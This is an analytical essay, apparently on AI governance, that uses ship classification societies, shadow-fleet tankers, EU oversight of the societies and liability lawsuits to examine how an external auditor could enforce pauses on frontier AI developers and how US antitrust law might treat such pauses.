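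Indian refiners also turned Sovcomflot's ships away for a while after the US sanctions. But in April 2024, 14 Sovcomflot tankers were carrying 11.3 million barrels of Russian crude to India, up from two tankers with 1.5 million barrels in March, according to S&P Global. These 14 were not necessarily the tankers on the US list.

By June 2026, IRClass had dropped 235 ships, mostly oil tankers, totaling about 13 million gross tons. Its chairman, Arun Sharma, said it stopped accepting sanctioned ships around 2023, according to MarineLink's *India's Ship Certifier Cancels Certification for More Than 200 Vessels Amidst Sanctions* (2026). Lloyd's List's *Russia's dark fleet tankers shift class to India Shipping Register* reports that about a third of the tankers classed with IRClass in 2023 belonged to the shadow fleet.

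Sharma warns in *Safety Oversight Must Not be Pushed Out of Sight* that a ship that loses established class "does not necessarily stop trading" and may move to a weaker society or a less transparent flag. He has a commercial reason to regret losing 235 ships, but the 12 tankers that moved to the Russian register support his point.

### How many of the ships are outside IACS

Estimates of the shadow fleet's size vary with the definition. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (Kaca and Pastucha, 2026), a report for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, uses data from a ship-tracking website on ships that carry Iranian and Venezuelan as well as Russian oil. Its figures for December 2025 imply a total of about 1,480 ships. S&P Global counted 978 oil tankers in September 2025, 18.5% of the world's total, according to (Re)in Asia's *Dark fleet risks continue to grow amid sanctions and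 tariff pressures* (2025). An earlier S&P Global count included tankers that Western authorities had confirmed as breaching sanctions and others at high risk of doing so.

It is harder to say how many of these ships have class from outside IACS. Kaca and Pastucha write that most tankers in Russia's shadow fleet use classification societies and insurers from outside the G7 and its partners, but they give no percentage. Their category also includes IRClass, which is a member of IACS.

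Insurance data give a rough upper limit. According to KSE (2025), a Ukrainian research institute, only 29.4% of the tankers that carried Russian crude in 2024 had cover from the International Group, whose 12 P&I clubs insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. For ships that carried only non-Russian cargo, the share was above 90%. If the clubs accept almost no ships from outside IACS, at most about 71% of the tankers carrying Russian crude had non-IACS class. The true share was probably lower, since a ship could have IRClass certification and a Russian insurer. That share has probably risen since 2024, as IRClass has dropped more ships.

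### Seven flags for one tanker

Owners of these ships seem to change flags even more readily than they change classification societies. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker Kiwala, and in September France detained the same ship under the name Boracay. It had claimed seven flags and changed its name five times, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russian Dark Fleet Looks for Further Flags of Convenience* (2025).

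Western governments have pressed small registries to expel sanctioned ships. Barbados had accepted tankers that other registries had expelled, and one round of sanctions in January 2025 covered 32 ships under its flag, Lloyd's List reported. Barbados had already said it would remove ships sanctioned by the UK. As registries like this one closed to these ships, more owners falsely claimed a flag.

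In November 2026 the IMO's database listed 587 ships with false flags, up from 529 in April, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). The IMO adds ships as it receives information about them, so the list probably misses some, and part of the increase may come from better reporting. Some of the registries are themselves fake, and in November the United States sanctioned a network of them (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Targets Fraudulent Ship Registries Used by Iran's Shadow Fleet*).

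A false flag makes a ship easier to stop. On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state has authority over it, but other countries may board a ship that has no nationality. *Europe Targets Shadow Fleet Tankers Falsely Flying Cameroon Flag, Sources Say* (Irish and Saul, 2026) reports that in July 2026 European forces were boarding tankers that falsely claimed Cameroon's flag. But boarding a ship doesn't always take it out of service. EU forces boarded the sanctioned tanker Soufia1 in the Arabian Sea, confirmed that it was stateless, and released it (*EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, gCaptain, 2026).

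Russia has responded by offering its own flag. Russian registrations of shadow tankers rose sharply in late 2025 and early 2026, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, and Russia has since moved to speed up registration. A Russian flag gives a tanker a real nationality and a flag state that wants the oil to keep moving.

### What is known about the ships' condition

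None of these withdrawals shows that a ship was unsafe. But the fleet is old, with an average age of 22 years in Kaca and Pastucha's data, compared with 13.2 for tankers worldwide in 2024. S&P Global reported that ships aged 20 or more accounted for 52% of the incidents DNV recorded in 2024. Those incidents involved all kinds of ships, and the figure doesn't show what share of the world's ships are that old.

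Kaca and Pastucha also list 25 incidents involving Russia's shadow fleet that the media reported between 2022 and March 2026. Nine were breakdowns of engines or other machinery, which is consistent with poor maintenance. But six were explosions, either unexplained or apparently caused by explosive devices, and these are weak evidence about maintenance. One of them was on a seven-year-old tanker. They acknowledge that no public database allows a comparison with other tankers.

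The Pablo, one of the tankers on the list, was due to be scrapped in 2018. Its owner sold it instead, and it changed flags several times. By 2023 it flew Gabon's flag, belonged to a shell company in the Marshall Islands, and had no valid insurance. On 1 May 2023 it exploded off Malaysia, killing three of the crew. It had recently unloaded its oil in China, so there was no major spill. The owners could not be reached, and the wreck lay abandoned until it was towed to Indonesia for scrapping in January 2024.

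The Caroline Bezengi, a tanker built in 2001, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman, fully loaded with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, and some of the oil reached the mainland. By September 2026, estimates of the clean-up cost ranged from $200 million to $500 million. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) reports that the registered owner had already dissolved and that no insurer had come forward.

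Port inspections would normally be better evidence than accidents, but shadow tankers make few port calls outside their own trading routes, according to The Maritime Executive's *Sanctions Have Not Slowed the Growth of the Shadow Fleet*. A low number of detentions might mean only that strict inspectors rarely see these ships. Certificates are also less reliable than they used to be. In June 2026 the Paris MoU, a group of port authorities that coordinates inspections in Europe and the North Atlantic, discussed how to deal with fraudulent certificates, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026).

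Records of abandoned crews point to badly run companies. In 2025 the transport workers' union federation and the International Labour Organization recorded 46 cases of abandonment on larger tankers and gas carriers. Infomarine's *Two thirds of tanker abandonments involve shadow fleet vessels* says 27 of these were on ships that Lloyd's List Intelligence places in the shadow fleet. That is 59%, although the article gives 66%. Either figure is about three times the shadow fleet's roughly 20% share of the world's tankers. An owner who stops paying the crew is unlikely to be paying for steel repairs, but abandonment is only indirect evidence of a ship's condition.

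### A complete second set of services

Withdrawing a ship's class usually works because insurers, flag states and charterers all act on it. The owner of a shadow tanker can replace each of them with one that doesn't require recognised class.

| Who has to accept the ship | In mainstream trade | In the sanctioned oil trade |
|---|---|---|
| Classification society | An IACS member | The Russian register or a little-known society; earlier, often IRClass |
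| Liability insurer | Usually an International Group club | A Russian insurer, a small or unknown one, or none |
| Flag state | A registry that acts on loss of class | Russia, a permissive registry, or a false flag |
| Ports | Ports that inspect and detain ships | Russian and some Asian ports, with transfers between ships at sea |
| Customer | Oil companies that vet ships | Traders and refiners who accept the risk for cheaper oil |

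Russia can provide most of the second set itself. By June 2022 Sovcomflot had insured all its cargo ships with Russian companies, and a state-controlled reinsurer backed those companies. Only the customers have to come from abroad, and discounts give them a strong incentive to buy. A refiner that buys 730,000 barrels at $10 below the market price saves $7.3 million on one cargo.

The owner of the Erika needed a certificate that Western charterers and European ports would accept, and only a recognised society could provide one. If RINA and the other IACS members had all refused the ship, its owner would probably have had to repair it properly or scrap it. Sovcomflot, by contrast, had a government that wanted its ships to sail and buyers who would take their cargo.

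An AI developer could also become independent of an evaluator if it had its own data centres, investors who didn't care about the evaluator's approval, customers at home, and a government that wanted its models. If it lost the evaluator's approval, it would lose some foreign business but could continue its training runs. A developer that depended on foreign chips or cloud computing would be easier to stop, provided the suppliers acted on the evaluator's decision.

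The second set of services may last. *Shipping's two-tier system is now a structural risk, nations warn* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Consultative Shipping Group, which represents the governments of shipping nations, published its first statement in 60 years and treated uninsured shadow fleets as a permanent feature of the industry.

### What it costs to do without recognised class

The second set of services is expensive, but it is hard to tell how much of the cost comes from losing class, because sanctions also cut these ships off from Western insurers, ports and banks.

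Kaca and Pastucha report that shipping a cargo of Russian crude from the Baltic to India cost $2–3 million in 2021 and about $5 million in early January 2025. The cost then rose to about $8 million after the United States put sanctions on more of the fleet, although attacks in the Red Sea and the supply of tankers also affected freight rates. On a cargo of 730,000 barrels, that $3 million increase is about $4 a barrel. If the oil sells for $60 a barrel, Russia loses about 7% of its value, which is significant but not enough to stop the trade.

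Sanctioned tankers carried 56% of Russia's seaborne crude exports in February 2026 and 62% in March, according to figures from the research group CREA that Kaca and Pastucha cite. Those months were unusual because the war with Iran had disrupted the oil market and the United States had temporarily eased some sanctions. But the tankers' share had already been 44% in the first three quarters of 2025.

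Russian demand initially raised the price of old tankers, and ships normally worth $10–15 million sold for $30–40 million. An owner could therefore make more by selling an ageing tanker into the shadow fleet than by scrapping it. But in 2026 sanctioned ships made up 58% of the tankers sold for scrap, although high freight rates kept scrapping overall near historic lows, according to USM's *More than half of tankers sent for scrapping are sanctioned vessels* (2026).

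Oil traders have asked the US government for approval to use some sanctioned tankers, according to *Oil Traders In Talks With US To Get Sanctioned Ships Back* (Kassai, Krishna Kumar and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that a tanker is worth more with access to mainstream trade than without it.

The EU's sanctions list identifies ships by IMO number, which stays with the hull when a ship is sold or renamed. A tanker that Washington has cleared can therefore remain barred from EU ports and insurers, even under a new owner. Ten of the 12 insurance clubs in the International Group are run from the UK, the EU or Norway, according to Morizur's *Can a US-Approved Sale Clean a Shadow Fleet Tanker?* The EU can also remove ships from its list, and in April 2026 it removed 11 tankers while adding 46 ships.

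The tanker owners' association Intertanko wants ships returning from the shadow fleet to pass new inspections and obtain recognised class and P&I cover, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to "Rehabilitate" Shadow Fleet*. Its members would face more competition if hundreds of tankers came back, so they benefit from strict conditions. But many of these ships have gone years without a proper inspection and could still be unsafe after coming off a sanctions list.

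## Governments and courts that hold the societies to account

Most tankers in the sanctioned oil trade still have certificates, because some society was willing to issue them and some flag state to accept them. A stricter society can't prevent this by contract. Governments have more power, because a society issues statutory certificates on a government's behalf. Courts can also make a careless society pay for damage.

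### Flag states that rely on the societies they oversee

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and SOLAS, a flag state remains responsible for the safety of its ships even if a private body certifies them, as Chambers' *On the nature of classification and statutory certification of vessels* explains. The IMO's Code for Recognized Organizations, mandatory since 2015, requires a flag state that delegates this work to check that the society is competent and independent, sign a written agreement with it, and monitor its surveys.

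Many flag states are badly placed to monitor the societies. De Bruyne points out in *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* that they often delegate inspections because the societies know more about inspecting ships. A registry without its own surveyors learns about a ship's condition mainly from the society it is supposed to check. It could have someone else repeat the survey, but the people best qualified to do that mostly work for other societies.

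Registries also earn fees from the ships they register, and owners can move their ships to another registry. The Maritime Executive's *EU Says Owners “Significantly Undermining” Recycling Regs by Flag Switches* describes an EU report on owners who avoid European recycling rules by changing flag shortly before they scrap a ship. A registry that supervised its societies strictly could lose ships in the same way.

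Competition doesn't always produce a bad registry, though. Liberia competes worldwide for foreign owners, and 4.4% of port inspections of its ships in Europe and the North Atlantic led to detention in 2023–2025, compared with 1.3% for Norway and 32% for Cameroon.

A flag state can also ignore a society that does its job, as Malta did with RINA's warning about the Erika's manager.

### How the EU supervises the societies

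EU countries may delegate statutory work only to societies that the European Commission recognises. After the Erika sank, the Commission proposed that it should be able to suspend or withdraw recognition itself, according to the European Parliament. The current rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009), and they give the Commission several ways to respond before it has to end a society's recognition:

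1. A member state asks the Commission to recognise a society. The society must be independent of shipowners and shipbuilders, employ enough qualified surveyors, and publish its rules and a register of its ships.
2. The Commission reassesses each recognised society at least every two years, together with the member state that proposed it.
3. If a society falls short, the Commission can order it to make improvements by a deadline.
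4. The Commission can fine the society up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the work that the regulation covers.
5. For repeated and serious failures, the Commission can withdraw recognition. It considers accidents involving the society's ships, how much of the fleet is affected, and whether fines have worked. A society can also lose recognition for trying to insure itself against the fines.

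The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) inspects the societies' offices for the Commission. Its inspectors spent four days at ABS's Shanghai office in March 2026 and sent their final report in July, according to EMSA's *Chronological list of inspections of Recognised Organisations* (2026). In late 2025 they visited the Dubai offices of Bureau Veritas and DNV, and the Polish register's head office in Gdansk.

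The regulation also required the recognised societies to set up an independent body by June 2011 to assess and certify their quality systems. The societies pay for this body, so it has some of the conflict of interest that they have with shipowners. But it covers all of them, and a society that dislikes its findings can't switch to a competitor. This makes it the closest thing shipping has to a mutual auditor, although it assesses inspectors rather than ships and has no power to stop anyone's work.

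### Two societies that the EU restricted

The Hellenic Register of Shipping was too small to meet the EU's criteria on fleet and staff, so in December 2001 the Commission gave it limited recognition, valid only in Greece and for three years. After the bulk carrier Iron Antonis sank in the Atlantic in 1994, killing all 24 crew, a Greek judge found the society's technical director guilty of negligence, according to Mondaq.

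In 2004, before the three years were up, Cyprus asked to be included and Greece asked for an unconditional extension. The *Commission Decision of 3 August 2005 on the extension of the limited recognition* (2005) noted that the society's safety and pollution record had been poor from 2000 to 2002 and had improved moderately in 2003. The European Commission extended recognition for another three years, but only for Greece and Cyprus.

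This limit did not take any ships out of service. An owner with a Greek-flagged ship in the Hellenic Register could keep it there, but an owner who wanted a Danish flag would have needed another society. Ships from outside the EU were not affected, because the recognition rules cover only the societies that EU countries may authorise.

The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping lost its entire role in the EU because of sanctions, not bad surveys. In October 2022 the EU ordered its members to withdraw the register's authorisations before 5 January 2023, as GVZH's *The Removal of RMRS from Transport Malta’s list of Authorised Classification Societies* explains. The EU also barred every ship the register certified from its ports, whatever flag the ship flew. Owners who wanted to trade with the EU therefore had to find another society, but those who traded elsewhere could stay, and in 2024 the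 register took in 12 tankers that IRClass had dropped.

The port ban put far more pressure on owners than the limits on the Hellenic Register did. But a government would struggle to justify banning every ship in a society's class just because the society's surveys were mediocre, since many of those ships would be sound.

### Detentions, society by society

Port inspectors check the societies indirectly, by finding defects the societies missed. When Paris MoU inspectors detain a ship, they record whether its society was responsible for any of the defects that justified the detention. In 2025 they detained ships 688 times and linked about 100 of those detentions to a society. The table uses three years of results from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

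| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions linked to the society | Rate | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Russian Maritime Register of Shipping | 146 | 0 | 0% | High |
| Indian Register of Shipping (IRClass) | 259 | 4 | 1.5% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
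| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | Low |

The performance levels allow for chance, which matters most for small societies. The Paris MoU takes a detention rate of 2% as its yardstick and calculates how many detentions a society with that rate might have through bad luck. For a society with *N* inspections, the upper limit is

0.02*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.02 × 0.98).

For Hellas Naval Bureau's 106 inspections, the limit for the low level is about 5. It had 6, so its level is low. The limit for the high level uses the same formula with minus signs in place of the plus signs.

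The high level covers a wide range of detention rates. ABS could have had 100 detentions instead of 5 and still kept it. RINA's rate is more than four times that of ABS, but both are rated high. The Paris MoU reports a measurable decline in the quality of some societies that has not yet changed their levels. It plans to introduce a new method in July 2027.

The Paris MoU (2026) has used the latest results since 1 July 2026. These results affect owners directly, because a ship can count as low-risk, and so be inspected less often, only if its society has a high performance level. An owner who moves to a weak society to avoid repairs can therefore expect more port inspections. This is one of the few penalties for class hopping that doesn't depend on the gaining society.

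The Russian register's perfect record shows the main weakness of the method. Inspectors can only assess ships that enter their ports, and the EU has barred the register's ships. The 146 inspections behind that record therefore provide very little evidence about the tankers that joined the register to carry sanctioned oil. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships now pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port.

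### The Nicholas H and the surveyor who changed his mind

People who suffer a loss can also sue a society. The best-known English case is the House of Lords' *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), which lawyers usually call *The Nicholas H*, after the ship.

In February 1986 the Nicholas H was carrying lead and zinc concentrate from South America when its hull cracked. It anchored off Puerto Rico, and the US Coast Guard persuaded the owners to call in their society, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NK). NK's surveyor recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. This would have meant unloading the cargo at great expense, and the owners objected. They had the cracks welded temporarily instead, and the surveyor agreed that the ship could finish its voyage. It sailed on 2 March, the welds cracked the next day, and it sank a week after leaving port.

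The cargo was worth more than $6 million. The cargo owners got only about $500,000 from the shipowners, because the law limits a shipowner's liability according to the size of the ship. They sued NK for the rest. For the appeal, everyone assumed that the surveyor's carelessness had caused the loss, so the judges only had to decide whether NK owed the cargo owners a duty of care.

They decided by four to one that it did not. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, thought that such a duty would upset how shipowners and cargo owners had agreed to divide their risks. Societies would pass the cost of claims on to shipowners, who would then lose the benefit of their limited liability. He also emphasised NK's public role as a non-profit organisation working for safety at sea. If cargo owners could sue, societies might become defensive and sometimes refuse to survey "the very vessels which most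 urgently require independent examination". Lord Steyn saw no reason why a duty would apply only to surveys of damaged ships, and NK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year.

Lord Lloyd disagreed. He saw no reason to treat a surveyor differently from a ship repairer, who has to pay for cargo he carelessly damages. An NK executive doubted that the society could survive such claims, but Lord Lloyd was sceptical because the court had no evidence about the cost of insurance. He also thought many people in shipping would welcome liability, because they were worried about the growing number of substandard societies.

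Lord Lloyd called the surveyor's practical control over the ship "absolute". The surveyor had no legal right to stop it sailing, but the shipowners would have lost their insurance and probably breached their mortgage if they had ignored him. The ship did not sail until he withdrew his refusal under pressure from the shipowners. The judgment gave the cargo owners no way to make NK pay for that decision, which removed one reason for a surveyor to resist such pressure.

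### Spain's billion-dollar claim against ABS

The tanker Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002, and its oil polluted the coast. ABS had classed the ship for its entire working life. Spain sued ABS in New York for more than $1 billion, according to *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2010).

Spain accepted that societies should not have to pay for ordinary negligence. It argued that ABS had been reckless, meaning it had disregarded an obvious and unjustifiably high risk. The trial judge ruled that ABS owed Spain no duty even to avoid recklessness, because the two lacked the right kind of prior relationship. On appeal, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit left that question open in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012) and ruled for ABS because Spain did not have enough evidence of recklessness.

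Much of Spain's evidence came from reforms that ABS itself had proposed. In February 2000, after the Erika sank, ABS called for immediate changes to the rules that all the leading societies followed:

- Surveyors would inspect the ballast tanks of ships over 15 years old every year. The societies adopted a weaker version. The court found that even the original proposal would not have covered the tank that Spain blamed for the sinking, because that tank could carry either cargo or ballast.
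- Two surveyors would attend special surveys. This rule took effect on 1 July 2001, about six weeks after the Prestige had finished its last special survey with no more than one surveyor present at a time.
- Owners of ships over 15 years old would have to pay for a computer analysis of metal fatigue. The other societies did not agree to this, and ABS did not introduce it alone.

The court decided that proposing a stricter rule did not prove that the old one was reckless. Otherwise, societies would have a strong reason not to propose improvements. But the court also gave ABS credit for following the industry's usual practice, since no society then used the fatigue analysis in its surveys of existing ships. That reasoning protects a society that is no worse than its competitors, even if all of them are too lenient.

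Other evidence was more embarrassing for ABS, which had announced a review of its records on 900 older ships but never meaningfully carried it out. Its head office renewed the Prestige's class certificate after reading only a summary of the steel measurements. Spain also said that the ship's captain had faxed an ABS subsidiary about serious defects three months before the sinking, but it could not show that the fax had reached ABS's managers. The case shows how hard it is for an outsider to prove recklessness in a large organisation, even with access to its internal documents.

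### RINA loses in France and in Luxembourg

The French courts held RINA liable for the Erika. Court-appointed experts concluded that the corrosion in the No. 2 ballast tanks was far beyond what a society should accept, and that RINA should have been able to detect it in 1999. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, upheld the finding of negligent certification. Under French law, a victim does not first have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, the issue that decided The Nicholas H.

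RINA and the other defendants were jointly and severally liable, so a claimant could demand the full amount from any of them. The damage came to roughly €500 million, of which RINA paid €35.8 million, or about 7%, according to Liability Risk and Insurance. RINA's payment was still more than the €20 million maximum fine that the Commission could now impose on a society that earned €400 million a year from recognised work.

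RINA raised a different defence when survivors and victims' relatives sued it in Genoa over the Al Salam Boccaccio '98, a Panamanian-registered ferry that sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. RINA argued that it had certified the ferry on behalf of Panama and so shared that country's immunity from foreign courts. But IISTL's *Classification societies are commercial* (2020) notes that the shipowner had chosen RINA and paid it.

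The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-641/18* (2020) that the Italian courts could hear the victims' case against RINA. It held that a society can claim immunity only where its work exercises the state's public powers, and it did not think that checking a ship against rules written by others met this test. Even when a society withdraws a certificate, the ship has to stop because the law requires it, not because the society has the power of a state. The court did not decide whether RINA had been negligent.

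If RINA had won, societies could have refused certificates with a government's authority and still had a government's immunity when they issued one carelessly. Victims would have had to seek compensation from Panama, which had left the inspection to RINA.

### Whether liability makes a society careful or defensive

De Bruyne argues that the threat of being sued should make societies more careful. They are professional organisations that can weigh costs and benefits, so liability should influence them more than it influences drivers, who already have their own safety to consider. He cites a study by Zabinski and Black that found that preventable harm to hospital patients increased after some US states capped malpractice damages. He acknowledges that other studies have found little or no deterrent effect, and that liability may deter societies less because they act both as private contractors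 and as agents of governments.

Suppose a proper survey costs a society $3,000 more than a careless one, and the careless survey adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that causes $100 million of damage. Carelessness then adds $10,000 of expected damage. A society that would have to pay for the damage has a good reason to spend the extra $3,000, but one that nobody can sue does better by being careless, unless it worries about its reputation.

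Lord Steyn's concern applies more to bad ships. An old tanker might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same accident even after a proper survey. The society should not be liable, because it was not negligent. But judges assess the survey after the ship has sunk, and they might wrongly blame the society half the time. The society's expected cost is then $50,000, so if it charges $30,000 for the survey, it will turn the ship away.

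That may be the right outcome if every society does the same, since the owner would have to scrap the ship or repair it thoroughly. It is worse if the ship ends up with a society that has too few assets to be worth suing. Liability works best when a ship can't trade without a certificate from a society that can afford to pay damages.

RINA's survival is some evidence against the claim that liability would ruin the societies, but RINA paid only a small share of the damage. Spain's claim was far larger. ABS had revenues of $122 million in 1990, so a $1 billion bill would have equalled about eight years of revenue. A cap on liability would make the risk easier to insure. Lord Lloyd cited salvors as a precedent. The House of Lords had held that they were liable for their employees' negligence and could not limit the amount. A few years later, in 1976, governments extended shipowners' liability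 limits to salvors.

In all four lawsuits, the plaintiffs accused a society of approving a ship it should have rejected. An AI evaluator would also have to worry about ordering a needless pause, which could cost a developer billions of dollars. If only developers could sue, the evaluator would have a financial reason to approve doubtful models. The contracts could protect it when it orders a pause in good faith, while leaving it liable to outsiders for careless approvals.

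### What a government adds to a private refusal

A society's refusal to certify a ship has more force when the law requires a certificate. Without one, the ship can't lawfully make an international voyage, so the owner can't simply breach the contract and pay damages, as an AI developer could under the 2023 proposal. Port officials can detain the ship without a contract with the owner. Governments can also act against a society that is too lenient, which the society's own clients have little reason to do.

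If a flag state authorises any society that applies, an owner who has lost one certificate can get another that is legally just as valid. The EU can stop its own members from using a poor society, but it can't stop other flag states, such as Cameroon. After Malta removed the Russian register, its authorised list included only 11 of the 31 societies in the Paris MoU's performance table. Most of the others have to get their statutory work from less selective flag states.

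A government that licensed AI evaluators, as one 2026 proposal recommends, could likewise give their decisions legal force at home. If a developer's home government wanted the model more than the pause, other countries could ban the finished product, much as port states turn ships away. But unlike a tanker, which has to enter a port to deliver its oil, a developer can train a model and use it internally without leaving the country that protects it.

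## Competition law: the case against the societies and a pause among AI developers

Where no government requires a certificate or a pause, private inspectors depend on agreements between competitors. The leading classification societies agree on how to treat a shipowner who wants to leave, and AI developers would have to agree, directly or through an auditor, on when to stop work. Competition law restricts both kinds of agreement. The European Commission used it against IACS in 2009, and in September 2026 subscribers to AI services sued four developers under it over an alleged slowdown.

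### How IACS kept other societies out

Many insurers favour or require class from an IACS member, so a society outside IACS has trouble competing however good its surveys are. Insurers wrote these rules to protect themselves from careless societies, but the rules also gave IACS's members some control over who could compete with them.

In a preliminary assessment of 12 May 2009, the European Commission alleged that IACS's membership criteria, rules and procedures broke the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition (Lloyd's List, *IACS agrees transparency measures*, 2009). The Commission was also concerned that non-members could not join IACS's technical working groups or see the background documents to its rules (European Sources Online). Without those documents, a society could copy a hull strength requirement but might not know the reasoning behind it, which would make the requirement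 harder to apply to an unusual ship.

According to a European Commission notice (2009), IACS disagreed with the assessment but offered commitments that would last five years. The Commission invited comments over the summer and made the commitments binding on 14 October 2009. It found no infringement, Lloyd's List (2009) reported, but could fine IACS if it broke the commitments. IACS had always said that its members cooperated in the interest of maritime safety, according to Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS' pledges on ship classification* (2009). The settlement left that argument untested, so it gives AI developers no precedent for a safety defence.

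### What the commitments changed

IACS's commitments, published as *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, let any society join if it met public criteria. A society had to write and update its own rules, survey ships both under construction and in service, employ enough surveyors for its fleet, stay independent of shipowners and shipbuilders, and pass the audits of IACS's quality scheme. A new member that had not yet contributed to IACS's technical work had no vote for up to three years. IACS had to check its members periodically and suspend or remove any that no longer qualified. A society that IACS rejected or removed was entitled to written reasons and could appeal to a board of independent adjudicators.

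Outsiders gained access to the technical rules and background documents at the same time as members, and could copy the rules into their own without paying. When IACS started new technical work, an outside society had a month to ask to join the working group, where it would get the same information as everyone else. But only the members could decide whether to send the group's recommendation to IACS's council.

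Each society chose the outside body that audited it under the quality scheme, so in principle it could avoid a strict auditor by hiring another, much as a shipowner can avoid a strict society. IACS had to set up procedures to make the auditors apply the same minimum requirements.

It is hard to say how much the commitments achieved. The Polish register rejoined IACS as a full member in 2011, but most societies are still outside it.

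The case shows that any attempt to stop switching can also weaken competition. If IACS could close its membership and every insurer refused ships classed by non-members, owners could not switch societies to avoid repairs, but they also could not leave if the members all raised their fees or became careless. The commitments addressed this by opening membership to any society that met the standard. Since members have to follow the transfer rules, admitting more societies could also leave owners with fewer ways to avoid repairs. Some would remain, because a society that makes its money from sanctioned tankers has no reason to apply.

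The Commission was concerned with who could join IACS, not with the conditions on owners who change society. The EU had adopted the regulation that covers transfers on 23 April 2009, 19 days before the preliminary assessment. IACS's transfer procedure also lets every owner move once the overdue repairs are done. An agreement among members never to class a ship that another had refused would be much closer to a boycott, and harder to defend.

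A mutual auditor that signed exclusive contracts with every frontier developer could shut out other evaluators in a similar way. It could copy IACS's remedies by publishing its thresholds and letting qualified evaluators take part, but it would have to keep its test questions private.

### Why a pause might be illegal in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

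Felstead argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, since competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Suppose two developers agree not to release a new model before June. Their customers lose whatever either would have released before then, and neither developer risks losing those customers to the other. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts condemn such agreements because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

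The outcome of that case was less automatic than the quotation suggests. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless competitors agree on some rules, and then struck the limits down. AI developers would find it hard to get the rule of reason applied at all. They can build frontier models without agreeing on anything, so they would have to argue that a pause provides something no developer can provide alone, such as proof that the others have stopped. That proof isn't a product that developers sell, although the public might value it.

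A developer's lawyers would worry about being sued as well as about losing. Felstead points out that private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies decide not to. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal six-month pause made each subscription worth $2 a month less. The loss would be $120 million, tripled to $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the developers.

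Legal doubt also makes the pause harder to enforce. US courts generally refuse to enforce a promise that would violate the Sherman Act. If an auditor sued a developer for continuing to train, the developer could argue that the pause was illegal from the start.

### Separate contracts with the same auditor

The legal risk depends on which version of the 2023 proposal the developers adopt. Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pausing, because Section 1 requires an agreement and each developer decides for itself. A direct agreement to pause carries the most risk. Felstead places the mutual auditor between these two and calls it "more defensible" than the direct agreement.

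That ranking is reasonable. A contract between a developer and its auditor looks like an ordinary purchase of a service, which courts normally judge under the rule of reason. The auditor sells no competing model, and it would order a pause because of a test result, not because prices were falling. The developers also wouldn't need to meet, so they would have fewer chances to discuss prices or release dates.

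But the contracts still link the competitors, because one developer's failed test restricts another's output. If developer A's model fails, developer B must stop work on a similar model, even if B's own model has passed every test. B would have little reason to promise this to an auditor unless A had made the same promise.

American courts have long been willing to infer a conspiracy from separate contracts of this kind, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight, so each knew that the others had received them. Each also had a strong reason to accept only if the others did. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the distributors had conspired, although there was no direct evidence that they had agreed with each other.

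Alaga and Schuett expect developers to join a mutual auditor only if their main competitors do, which would give a plaintiff similar evidence. The developers could weaken the evidence of an agreement by having the auditor announce a failure and letting each developer decide how to respond. Pausing would then be voluntary again, though the developers would have better information. More generally, according to Felstead, the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for defecting, also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

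### Whether safety is a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethical rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". As Felstead explains, Congress had already decided that competition produces better outcomes, so courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

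AI developers would make much the same argument about a race to build stronger models, but their restriction would be narrower. The engineers' rule applied to both simple and complicated projects, while a pause would start only after a model failed a test and would end once the auditor was satisfied.

Felstead also suggests that frontier AI may be different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the transaction. A client can pay more for a careful engineer, but someone harmed by an AI-designed pathogen has no say in which model the pathogen's makers used. A court might therefore be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a failed evaluation.

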